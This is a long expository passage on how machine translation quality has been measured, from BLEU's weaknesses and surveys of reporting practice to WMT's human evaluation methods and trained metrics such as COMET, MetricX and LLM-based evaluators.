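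An entry that people had edited is weak evidence about automatic systems. Callison-Burch had also written the description of that entry for the contest, though NIST's judges did the rating. Most of the other six systems were tuned to BLEU, and BLEU still ranked the six fairly well. If tuning raises scores by similar amounts, it does little harm to the ranking among tuned systems but puts untuned ones at a disadvantage. Six systems are too few to establish this, though the second case fits the pattern.

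Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial program based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems for translating French into English. One statistical system was trained on 14 to 15 million words of European Parliament proceedings in each language, and the other on only 1/64 of that material, a fraction chosen so that its BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied. The test sentences came from the same proceedings as the training data, which helped the statistical systems reproduce the expected wording. That advantage is real for parliamentary text, but BLEU evidently gave it far more weight than the judges did.

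The critique still recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system, for comparing systems of similar design, and for tuning weights "until a better metric has been proposed". It advised against using BLEU to compare very different designs or to detect improvements that occur rarely in a test set. It also suggested re-examining research that had failed to raise BLEU, such as work on syntax and on choosing between the senses of a word. Some of those ideas may have improved translations without anyone noticing.

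### What 769 papers reported

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, measured how the field behaved after BLEU's faults were known. They read all 769 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020 that had "MT" or "translation" in the title and compared the quality of at least two systems.

BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. That share reached 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Earlier papers had more often added TER or METEOR. Meanwhile, researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics, generally with evidence that they agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in any conference paper on translation. Only RIBES and chrF, which compares sequences of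 characters instead of words, were used in more than two papers.

Statistical practice got worse too. In the best year, 2011, 65% of papers tested whether their differences in score could be due to chance, and the share fell sharply after 2016. Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015 but reached nearly 40% in 2019 and 2020. The two trends are connected because a significance test needs the other system's translations, which a copied score doesn't include. In those two years, 17.4% of papers combined all five bad practices: relying on BLEU alone, copying some of the scores, not testing for significance, not using a standard scoring program and comparing systems built on different data.

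Marie and colleagues illustrated the risk with entries from the 2020 WMT contest. For Japanese to English, one system led by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant margin, but the runner-up was barely ahead on chrF and human judges ranked it first. In another test, they replaced a single sentence of one system's output with the same token repeated 10,000 times. Its BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The size of a difference is therefore a poor guide to whether it would hold on other sentences.

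Two newer counts show how slowly this changed. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, inspected 345 papers. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from thousands of text-generation papers, about 850 of them on translation.

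| Survey | Papers from | Share reporting BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Marie and colleagues | 2010–2020 | 98.8% |
| Cavalin and colleagues | 2020–2023 | 98.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, all translation papers | 2020–2025 | 81.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, papers on translation only | 2020–2025 | 87.4% |

The drop in the last two rows is partly due to differences in method. Cavalin and colleagues included "BLEU" among the title words they searched for, which may have raised their figure, and Yang and colleagues also counted papers in which translation was only one of several tasks. The metrics reported alongside BLEU changed more clearly. From 2022, the second most common metric in translation papers was COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. Authors mostly added such metrics and kept BLEU, a pattern that Yang and colleagues call "metric inertia".

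Human evaluation remained uncommon. In the lecture *MT Evaluation*, Kocmi (2022) cited a survey by Marie and colleagues and said that under 10% of papers included any human evaluation. Yang and colleagues found 26%, but Marie and colleagues had not counted evaluations that looked only at particular kinds of error.

### Comparison with earlier papers

These counts don't explain why researchers behaved this way. Marie and colleagues assumed that researchers either wanted their results to be comparable with earlier ones or found differences in BLEU easier to interpret than differences in an unfamiliar metric. The well-documented practice of copying scores from earlier papers fits the first explanation. Someone who copies a result from a 2016 paper has to use that paper's metric, which was nearly always BLEU. Each new paper then adds another BLEU score for later researchers to copy. The thesis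 *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* still counts this "valuable historical record" among BLEU's advantages.

Much of that record was not comparable, however. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, pointed out that papers often don't report which BLEU settings were used. The most important setting is tokenization, which is how a program divides text into the units that BLEU counts as words. If one research group splits hyphenated words and another doesn't, the same translation has a different number of words and matches. Some groups also convert everything to lower case, so words that differ only in capitalization count as matches.

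Post scored the output of one system from the 2017 WMT contest under several common BLEU settings. For German to English, the score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0 without any change to the translation. Across twelve language directions, the range averaged about one point, as large as many of the improvements papers reported. The number of reference translations matters even more. The system's English-to-Finnish output scored 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two.

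Post then tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, but could not determine them with certainty for four, including the paper by Bahdanau and colleagues that introduced attention, the one on Google's 2016 system and the one that introduced the Transformer. Even the test set could be ambiguous. WMT's 2014 English–German set, a standard benchmark for years, exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers did not know this.

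Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the references itself, so users can't alter them, and applies the same tokenization as WMT. It also prints a short code that records the settings, and scores with the same code are comparable. Adoption was slow at first, but Cavalin and colleagues found that about 54% of the BLEU-reporting papers they inspected cite it.

SacreBLEU made new scores comparable with each other but couldn't do the same for scores already published. It may also have prolonged the use of BLEU by removing one of the practical reasons to switch, although it computes chrF as well. Publishing each system's translations along with its scores would have reduced the need to keep using BLEU for comparison, because anyone could then have rescored old systems with a new metric.

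### Contests, software, cost and reviewers

NIST's contests gave BLEU official standing. BLEU was the official metric of the 2006 round, one year after the contest in which it had ranked the judges' favourite system sixth. Forty organisations took part in the 2006 round, including Google, IBM and Microsoft Research. NIST (2006) stated with the results that no single metric was "completely indicative of all aspects of system performance". It had also computed METEOR and TER scores and collected human assessments, but the public version of the results listed only BLEU scores.

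BLEU's official role is documented, but its effect on the entrants has to be inferred. The contests were part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, so a good BLEU score plausibly helped a group's standing with a major funder. The WMT contests created the opposite incentive, since they ranked systems by human judgement every year.

The role of software in keeping BLEU the standard is better documented. By 2006, according to Callison-Burch and colleagues, researchers used BLEU both to tune systems with MERT and to evaluate them. A system tuned to BLEU tends to look best when judged by BLEU, so its developers had a reason to report that score, though nobody has measured how often this influenced their choice.

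Neural systems don't need MERT, but BLEU has still been used in their training. Training programs periodically test the unfinished model on a separate sample of text and keep the version that does best. Marie and colleagues set the program to choose that version by BLEU when they trained systems to illustrate the faults of BLEU-based evaluation. This is far weaker optimisation than using BLEU as a reward, since it only selects among a few dozen versions at most, but it happens automatically in experiments that have nothing to do with metrics.

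Default settings can be just as persistent. SacreBLEU and Moses both compute BLEU from totals over the whole test set. Cavalin and colleagues reported that, on data from 2023, averaging the scores of individual sentences agreed better with human ratings. Only one of the 341 papers they found using BLEU averaged scores this way.

Cost explains why developers preferred BLEU to human judges, but not why they preferred it to other automatic metrics such as chrF, which is just as fast and free and depends less on tokenization. They had a stronger reason to prefer BLEU to metrics based on neural networks, which need more computing power and cover fewer languages. COMET supported about 100 languages in 2021, and Cavalin and colleagues note that nearly 7,000 lack enough data even to train a translation system. Yang and colleagues think datasets also help keep BLEU in use, because most supply a single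 reference translation, which encourages a quick count of matching words.

The evidence about reviewers consists of testimony and a few examples. Marie and colleagues found a 2017 conference review whose author was "rather suspicious" because a paper reported METEOR but not BLEU. They also wrote that reviewers sometimes asked authors to remove other metrics. In *NLG Evaluation*, a retrospective on evaluating generated text, Reiter (2026) recalls that by 2010 translation papers "were expected to use BLEU", and says that reviewers in the wider field often take little interest in whether a metric is valid. It is unknown how many authors reported BLEU mainly to satisfy a reviewer, but they would have needed only a few such reviews to learn what was expected.

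### What the reliance cost

The largest test of BLEU as a guide to decisions came from Microsoft. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems. The company had collected these ratings between 2018 and 2021 while developing its translation service. Paid bilingual annotators rated each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text, without seeing a reference translation. Many comparisons were between Microsoft's best system at the time and a candidate to replace it.

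The table gives the percentage of system pairs in Kocmi and colleagues' study for which a metric's scores favored the same system as the annotators' scores. The "significant" column covers pairs whose human scores differed by more than chance would explain (p below 0.05), and the next column covers the less clear-cut of these pairs (p between 0.001 and 0.05). The last column covers pairs that differed significantly on transcripts of parliamentary discussions.

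| Metric | All pairs (3,344) | Significant (1,717) | Less clear-cut (541) | Discussions (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 90.6 | 93.6 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| TER | 75.6 | 89.2 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 74.3 | 61.5 |

In the less clear-cut cases, a team that followed BLEU would have chosen the worse system about one time in four, compared with one in ten for COMET. On parliamentary discussions, BLEU was wrong nearly four times in ten, not much better than chance, though this figure is imprecise because it comes from only 78 pairs.

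Kocmi and colleagues concluded that relying on BLEU alone had hindered the development of better models and led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy. They advised against using BLEU and recommended COMET as the main metric, with chrF for languages that COMET doesn't support.

The accuracy figures make it very likely that teams made bad decisions, but they don't measure the harm, which is small when a team picks the worse of two nearly equal systems. The figures may also miss the most harmful mistakes, because a model that a team drops early for a low BLEU score never reaches the annotators and so can't appear among the pairs. The English-to-German system that Google developed on paraphrased references, described earlier, would have been dropped this way if it had been judged by its BLEU score.

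### The case for BLEU

Several researchers who documented BLEU's faults also defended it. Post called it on the whole "a boon to the community" and said that it and large human evaluations had guided the field through fifteen years of progress. In 2018 Ehud Reiter published a structured review of BLEU's validity, covering 284 correlations with human evaluation from 34 papers. He found that the evidence supported using BLEU as a diagnostic tool when developing translation systems, but not to judge individual texts, evaluate other kinds of generated text, or test scientific hypotheses. By that standard, most papers surveyed by Marie and colleagues misused BLEU, because they relied on it to establish that one method was better than another.

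BLEU also did respectably in WMT's yearly comparisons of metrics with human scores. These are the system-level correlations that Kocmi collected for the lecture:

| Metric | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| chrF | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

chrF was slightly ahead in every year but the last. Its poor result in 2020 came from language pairs involving Chinese, and without them it was ahead again, by 0.86 to 0.83.

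Such correlations make all metrics look better than they are, though. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that they depend heavily on outliers, systems much better or worse than the rest. If nine systems have completely unrelated BLEU and human scores, with a standard deviation of one point on each scale, adding a tenth system that is ten points worse on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.91. The increase shows only that the metric can identify a terrible system, which anyone could do by reading a page of its output. The human-aided entry of 2005 had the opposite effect, lowering the correlation even though BLEU and human scores agreed strongly on the other six systems. Mathur and colleagues recommended comparing pairs of systems and counting both kinds of mistake: accepting a gain that people don't see, and rejecting one that they do.

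Microsoft's figures compare pairs of systems, and they support part of the defence of BLEU. BLEU agreed with the annotators on three quarters of all pairs, including many where the two systems were practically equal. A free, repeatable signal of that quality is useful to a developer who tries a new idea every day. It is much less suitable as the sole basis for a published claim or a decision to deploy a system.

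The same figures also suggest that the field lost less than one might expect by ignoring most of the 108 new metrics. Switching from BLEU to chrF would have raised accuracy over all pairs by only one percentage point, and chrF did slightly worse on parliamentary discussions. The comparison includes only a few of the alternatives, and it may not hold for older systems because all those tested were neural. The large improvement came from metrics trained on human ratings, such as COMET, which dates from 2020. Before then, researchers who stayed with BLEU lost a little accuracy but could still compare new results with old ones, at least approximately. After 2020, staying with BLEU meant losing nine percentage points of accuracy.

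## Human judgement as the check on automatic scores

While most papers relied on BLEU alone, WMT ranked the systems in its yearly contest by human judgement. Its organisers soon began to test metrics against the same judgements, which gave the field new evidence each year about how well BLEU matched them. That evidence depended on the quality of the judgements, and WMT changed how it collected them several times.

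### Volunteers and five-point scales

The first contest, in 2005, used only automatic scores. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports the first one with human scores. Fourteen teams translated between English and French, German or Spanish. Koehn and Monz had no money for judges, so entrants and other volunteers spent about 180 hours judging. Each judge saw five systems' translations of a sentence at a time and scored each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency.

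Almost all the judges in Koehn and Monz's evaluation found it hard to keep to a consistent standard. One judge's adequacy scores averaged 2.56 and another's 4.13. Translations into German, which had the lowest average BLEU (14.0), got higher adequacy scores than translations into French, which had the highest (28.3), because different people judged them. Judges also tended to use the scale to rank the five translations in front of them, so a 4 could mean a good translation or the best of five poor ones. Koehn and Monz therefore subtracted each judge's average for the sentence, which left only relative scores. Even then, the human scores distinguished only about half of the pairs of systems with statistical confidence, while BLEU, computed on many more sentences, distinguished three quarters.

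BLEU did not always rank systems correctly. On French parliamentary text, Systran, the rule-based program from the 2006 critique, had the lowest BLEU score (21.4), but judges rated it far above a statistical system that scored 24.1. On political commentary, which none of the systems had been trained on, Systran came first in English-to-French on both BLEU and human scores. BLEU therefore underrated Systran mainly on the kind of text the other systems had been trained on.

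In 2007 more than 100 judges gave 330 hours, and the organisers compared ways of asking them. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, reported agreement as kappa,

$$K=\frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

where $P(A)$ is how often two judgements agree and $P(E)$ how often they would agree by chance. Koehn's rule of thumb was that values below 0.4 are a reason to worry.

| Task | Agreement between judges | By chance | Kappa between judges | Kappa, same judge twice |
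|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score fluency, 1 to 5 | 40% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Score adequacy, 1 to 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Rank whole sentences | 58% | 33% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Rank translations of one phrase | 71% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Ranking was more consistent than scoring, and WMT made it the official method from 2008.

### Testing the metrics

The organisers also compared 11 metrics with the 2007 human judgements. BLEU came fourth, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best metric, at 0.79, checked whether output and reference agreed on who did what to whom. Systran came first in 32% of the human rankings but 2% of the metrics' rankings. The University of Edinburgh's statistical systems came first in 20% of the human rankings and 41% of the metrics' rankings.

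In 2008 this comparison became a contest. The call for entries, WMT's *Shared Task* (2008), invited developers to rank the translation systems with their metrics and promised to correlate the results with the human evaluation. This was a fairer test than most metrics get in the papers that introduce them, because the developers chose neither the systems nor the judges. WMT (2009) offered entrants the previous year's translations and judgements so they could adjust their metrics' settings. Researchers later trained neural metrics on such data.

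Other metrics beat BLEU in every one of these contests up to 2019, according to Mathur and colleagues. So the researchers who ran and entered WMT had regular evidence from their own judges that better metrics existed.

Relative ranking also had faults. According to slides from WMT (2016), judges compared five translations at a time, and the organisers broke each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons. A system that happened to meet strong rivals would lose more of these, so the organisers used TrueSkill, a method for rating game players, to estimate each system's strength. These estimates rank the systems against each other but don't measure whether any of them translates well.

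Direct assessment replaced ranking in 2017. A judge sees one translation at a time and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well it conveys the meaning. The organisers discard scores from judges who fail hidden quality checks, put the other judges' scores on a common scale and average them. For translation into English, most judges were crowd workers, who compared the output with a reference translation and didn't need to know the source language. This let the organisers collect 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system for many language pairs.

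### How one bad system flatters a metric

Mathur and colleagues examined the 2019 contest, which used direct assessment. The usual test of a metric was its Pearson correlation with human scores over all the systems in a language pair, often only 10 to 15. The outliers described in the previous section can inflate this correlation enough to hide serious mistakes, as in this invented example:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
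|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 30 |
| 2 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 72 | 32 |
| 4 | 71 | 33 |
| 5 | 70 | 34 |
| 6 | 40 | 15 |

The metric puts the five good systems in exactly the wrong order, so its correlation over those five is −1. Adding system 6 raises the correlation to 0.95, although the metric ranks only 5 of the 15 pairs correctly.

Counting standard deviations from the mean fails to detect this outlier because System 6 itself raises the standard deviation to 13.1, so it is only two standard deviations below the mean. Mathur and colleagues use medians instead. The median human score is 71.5, and the median distance from it is 1.5, which they multiply by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. System 6 is 14 of these units below the median, far past their cutoff of 2.5.

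Here are some of the correlations they found for the real systems, before and after removing outliers. ESIM is a trained neural metric, and YiSi-2 compares the output with the source text rather than a reference.

| Language pair | Outliers removed | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
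| Chinese–English | 2 of 15 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.62 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

For English to German, BLEU appeared to match human judgement nearly as well as ESIM until the two outlier systems were removed. YiSi-2's scores had essentially no correlation with human judgement on the other 20 systems. Removing outliers isn't always right, though. In the Gujarati case, most metrics overrated a bad system, and leaving it out hides that mistake.

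The same study found that correlations over only four systems vary widely at any level of quality. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on those ranked first to fourth. This cast doubt on a more alarming result from the 2019 contest. Its organisers had found that some correlations fell to zero or below when they kept only the four best systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations.

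Mathur and colleagues then compared pairs of systems. When two systems' BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant margin of up to 3 points, their human scores did not differ significantly in more than half of the cases. Most papers at the time claimed gains of 1 to 2 points. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people still preferred one of the systems about half the time. All these figures assume that direct assessment is accurate, which a study published a year later gave reason to doubt.

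### An MQM annotation

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed having professional translators mark errors instead of giving a score. They adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two EU projects that classifies translation errors. The annotator reads the source and the translation as parts of a whole document, highlights each error in a segment (usually a sentence), and assigns it a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. A major error may mislead or confuse the reader. A minor one is noticeable but does not change the meaning. The annotator marks at most five errors per segment, and the score is the sum of their weights:

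| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to separate the errors, or unrelated to the source | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Suppose the source is the German sentence *Der Ausschuss hat die Abstimmung wegen des Streiks auf nächste Woche verschoben*, and the outputs are A and B from the first section. Output A, *the committee postponed the strike until next week because of the vote*, has two mistranslated words. Under the guidelines, each is a separate error, so A gets 10 points. Output B, *owing to the strike the panel delayed the vote until next week*, has no clear error. A strict annotator might mark *panel* as a minor terminology error, for 1 point. If two others mark nothing, the average is 0.33. MQM counts errors, so lower is better, and B scores much better than A, whereas the BLEU scores put A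 ahead by 0.70 to 0.38.

The weights are partly a matter of convenience. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. They did not measure how much more a major error bothers a reader than a minor one.

### Experts against WMT's raters

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to ten translations, including human ones, of each of two test sets from the 2020 contest, English to German and Chinese to English. Each language pair had six professional annotators, with three assigned to each segment. Together they made more than 100,000 annotations. The table shows some of the Chinese-to-English results, with ranks among the nine translations that WMT's crowd workers had also rated.

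| Version | Crowd rank | MQM rank | MQM points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 9 | 1 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 2 | 5.03 |
| WeChat AI | 3 | 3 | 5.13 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 8 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 5.85 |

The crowd ranked the professional human translation last, below eight machine translations. Across all nine versions, the published crowd and MQM scores have a correlation of −0.69. Without the human translation, the correlation is 0.28. Although the human translation is an outlier, it should stay in the comparison because the crowd made a serious mistake in ranking it last.

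For English to German, WMT had used a mix of researchers and translators. They did somewhat better, but they ranked a reference paraphrased by Google's method last of ten. The professionals ranked it third, behind the two ordinary human translations and ahead of every machine translation. WMT's raters evidently preferred literal translations, which BLEU also scores higher.

To test whether the raters or the scoring method made the difference, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a second group of professionals score the same translations from 0 to 6. These professionals ranked all the human translations above the machine translations in both languages and mostly agreed with MQM on the order of the systems, while the crowd workers did neither. The choice of raters therefore mattered more than the scoring method for ranking systems. The method still mattered for single segments,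 where the two groups of professionals agreed only moderately.

The study also used Kendall's tau to compare automatic metrics with the MQM ranking. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The figures for WMT's raters can be calculated from the published scores.

| Compared with MQM | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
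| WMT's raters | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| All metrics, average | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| BLEU, TER, chrF and variants, average | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| All metrics, average, human translations included | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The average metric agreed with the experts better than WMT's own raters did. The comparison covered only seven machine systems in one language pair and eight in the other, so the exact values mean little, and for Chinese the average correlation was not statistically significant. Older metrics also did well, so the result did not support replacing BLEU. The metrics did well only at ranking machine systems. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations, agreement nearly vanished because the metrics did not score these as better.

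MQM has weaknesses too, including disagreement between annotators. Professional annotators' average scores for Chinese to English ranged from 3.5 to 6.3 points, even though each annotated a similar amount of output from every system. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement between annotators of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and describes this as significantly better than the agreement with simple scores.

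Human judgement is also expensive. Freitag and colleagues cite an estimate of about a dollar per segment for three annotators, which would put the cost of their study at around $34,000. By resampling their data, they calculated that reproducing the full ranking with a tau of 0.9 would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, where the systems were closer together.

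### Cheaper annotation

Error Span Annotation (ESA), introduced in 2024, was designed to keep the benefit of marking errors with less work for annotators. They highlight major and minor errors without classifying them, then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. They choose the score themselves, so it doesn't depend on fixed weights. But because annotators see each translation alone, they may overlook an error in one system's output and notice the same error in another's.

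*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) puts several translations of a document side by side, as WMT did with sentences in 2006. Annotators still score each translation separately. The scale now moves in steps of 5 and includes descriptions. For example, 65 to 80 means that a translation needs only light proofreading. Professional translators tested the method on English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a human translator.

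| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Average gap when one annotator repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Showing annotators three translations at once cut annotation time by 31%, so a thousand segments would take 15 hours instead of 22. The evidence that it improves annotation quality is weaker. Annotators agreed with one another most when they saw three translations, but their agreement with their own repeated scores was not highest in that setup, and the test covered one language pair and 97 segments. Having a better translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, so this long-standing worry proved minor.

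When three translations were on screen, the human translation scored 81.3, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.2 and another system at 82.6. In 2021, the fact that MQM ranked human translators first counted in its favour, but ranking them first is no longer a safe test of an evaluation method.

Another way to save money, described in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), is to combine a few human scores with many automatic ones. Suppose a metric puts system X ahead of system Y by 3 points over 10,000 segments. People have also scored both systems on 500 of these segments, where X leads by 2.5 points on the metric but only 1 point in the human scores. The metric overstates X's lead by 1.5 points on those segments, and subtracting this from 3 gives a corrected lead of 1.5 points. The full method also weights how much the metric counts, and its estimate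 is unbiased even if the metric is biased. The share of human annotation saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences on single segments, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% and one of 0.3 about 9%.

### "Stop Using BLEU"

By 2022 the organisers of the metrics contest no longer trusted WMT's ordinary ratings and collected their own with MQM. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) had the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust".

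Google paid for 11 professional translators to annotate English to German and Chinese to English, and Unbabel, a translation company, paid for four annotators for English to Russian. They annotated 16 versions of each segment, with 1,315 segments for each of the two pairs from English and 1,875 for Chinese to English, or roughly 72,000 annotations in total. According to the 2021 estimate, this was more than enough for English to German but only half the amount needed for Chinese to English.

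The organisers ranked 20 metrics by their weighted average place over 201 tasks. One task, picking the better system of each pair, carried a quarter of the weight. The others differed in language pair, type of text, measure of agreement and whether the metric scored systems or segments. Metrics tied if the difference between them could be due to chance, so an average near 1 means a metric was nearly always in the leading group.

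The report also checked the metrics against human ratings from the translation contest. Bilingual raters, mostly professionals, had scored translations in 13 language pairs against the source text, and crowd workers had scored translations into English from six languages against a reference translation. The last two columns show how often each metric agreed with these raters about which of two systems was better.

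| Metric | Average place (MQM) | Agreement with bilingual raters | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | 1.20 | 86% | 62% |
| COMET-22 | 1.32 | 84% | 63% |
| UniTE | 1.86 | 85% | 62% |
| COMETKiwi (no reference) | 2.70 | 84% | 62% |
| BERTScore | 3.88 | 76% | 67% |
| chrF | 4.70 | 76% | 67% |
| spBLEU | 4.97 | 75% | 67% |
| BLEU | 5.31 | 71% | 65% |

BLEU ranked 19th of 20 metrics, last among those that use a reference translation. The top four were neural networks trained on human ratings. COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also ranked above BLEU.

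Most of the ratings used to train such metrics came from news, so it was unclear whether the metrics would work on other kinds of text. The organisers tested them on news, social media, conversations and e-commerce, and the trained metrics beat the word-matching metrics on all four. Four further test sets paired correct translations with deliberately wrong ones. The trained metrics again did better overall, though several had trouble with names, numbers and units of measurement.

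Google and Unbabel paid for the annotation, and their own metrics, MetricX and COMET, took the first two places in the metrics contest. The bilingual raters' scores are therefore important support for that result, because the organisers of the translation contest collected them separately and they produce much the same ranking.

Judged by the crowd workers' ratings instead, spBLEU was the best metric and MetricX was among the worst. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers compare the wording of a translation with the reference and pay little attention to meaning, which is also how BLEU works. Rejecting the ratings only because they favour BLEU would be circular, but there were other reasons to do so. Quality checks had already removed 63% of the crowd's annotations, no metric agreed with the remainder on more than 67% of pairs, and in 2020 a professional translator had scored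 below eight machines on the same kind of rating.

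## Metrics trained on human ratings

The trained metrics that beat BLEU in 2022 don't depend on matching words, so a correct paraphrase can score well. But they also reflect the peculiarities of the human ratings they were trained on, including which languages and subjects the ratings cover and what methods the raters used.

### How COMET scores a translation

The best known of these metrics is COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced at Unbabel in 2020. It takes the source sentence, the system's output and a reference translation as input. An encoder network, XLM-RoBERTa, turns each word or word piece into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. XLM-RoBERTa had already learned to fill in missing words in text from about 100 languages. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even in different languages, though the match between languages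 is rough.

COMET encodes the three texts separately and averages the word vectors of each, which leaves one vector per text: $s$ for the source, $h$ for the output and $r$ for the reference. It then combines them into one long list:

$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the numbers in matching positions. Where $h$ has 0.8 and $r$ has 0.5, $h\odot r$ has 0.4 and $|h-r|$ has 0.3. A small second network, the regressor, turns the list into a score. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average squared difference between this score and the human rating.

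The averaging may explain why several trained metrics had trouble with names and numbers in the 2022 contest. A wrong digit affects only one word among many, so it may barely change the average.

Rei and colleagues trained three versions of COMET on different kinds of human judgement. The first learned to predict how many edits a person had needed to correct a translation, using 173,000 examples. The second learned from MQM scores for only 12,000 translated customer-support messages. The third learned from WMT's direct assessments, which are ratings from 0 to 100. It has no regressor and is trained to place the vector of the better of two translations closer to the source and reference than the vector of the worse one.

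The metrics were tested on pairs of translations from English into eight languages, which people had rated more than 25 points apart. BLEU picked the better translation in 68% of cases. BERTScore, which compares the encoder's word vectors without any training on ratings, did so in about 75%, and the three versions of COMET in between 75% and 79%. Most of the improvement over BLEU therefore came from the encoder, and training on ratings added at most a few points.

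### Other designs

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built BLEURT, a metric that scores translations into English without using the source text. Its network, BERT, processes the output and the reference together, so it can compare them word by word before producing a score. Only 5,360 human ratings were available for the 2017 contest, so they first trained the network to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, for pairs of original and altered Wikipedia passages. They made 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million passages by replacing words, dropping words, or translating a passage into another language and back. This stage raised the metric's agreement with human ratings on the 2017 data from 0.598 to 0.625 (Kendall's tau), compared with 0.324 for BLEU.

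Google's MetricX predicts MQM points, so lower scores are better. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model. It learns first from direct assessments, then from a mix of those and MQM scores. The training data also include artificial bad translations of kinds that real systems rarely produce, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

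*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) added error marking to COMET. Besides scoring the sentence, it highlights the words it classifies as wrong and gives each error a category.

Quality estimation (QE) models don't use a reference, so they can score a translation of any text, including text that nobody has translated before. COMETKiwi is the QE counterpart of COMET, and MetricX-25 works with or without a reference. Without one, MetricX-25's agreement with professional annotators on single segments of English-to-German text from 2024 fell only slightly, from 55.5% to 54.8%.

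GEMBA, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, needs no training on ratings. It sends an LLM the source and the translation with instructions to assess the quality, and a program extracts the score from the reply. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) lists three versions. The LLM gives a single score in GEMBA-DA, a list of MQM-style errors in GEMBA-MQM, and marked errors followed by a score in GEMBA-ESA.

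Their own metric, Remedy-R, is an LLM trained to write such assessments. In training, it analyzed and scored both translations in each of about 60,000 pairs, and it was rewarded only if its scores ranked them in the same order as the human ratings. In one German translation, a passage about a gig worker being "worked to the bone" had become nonsense about wages expiring. Remedy-R identified the error in its analysis and gave the translation 65 out of 100.

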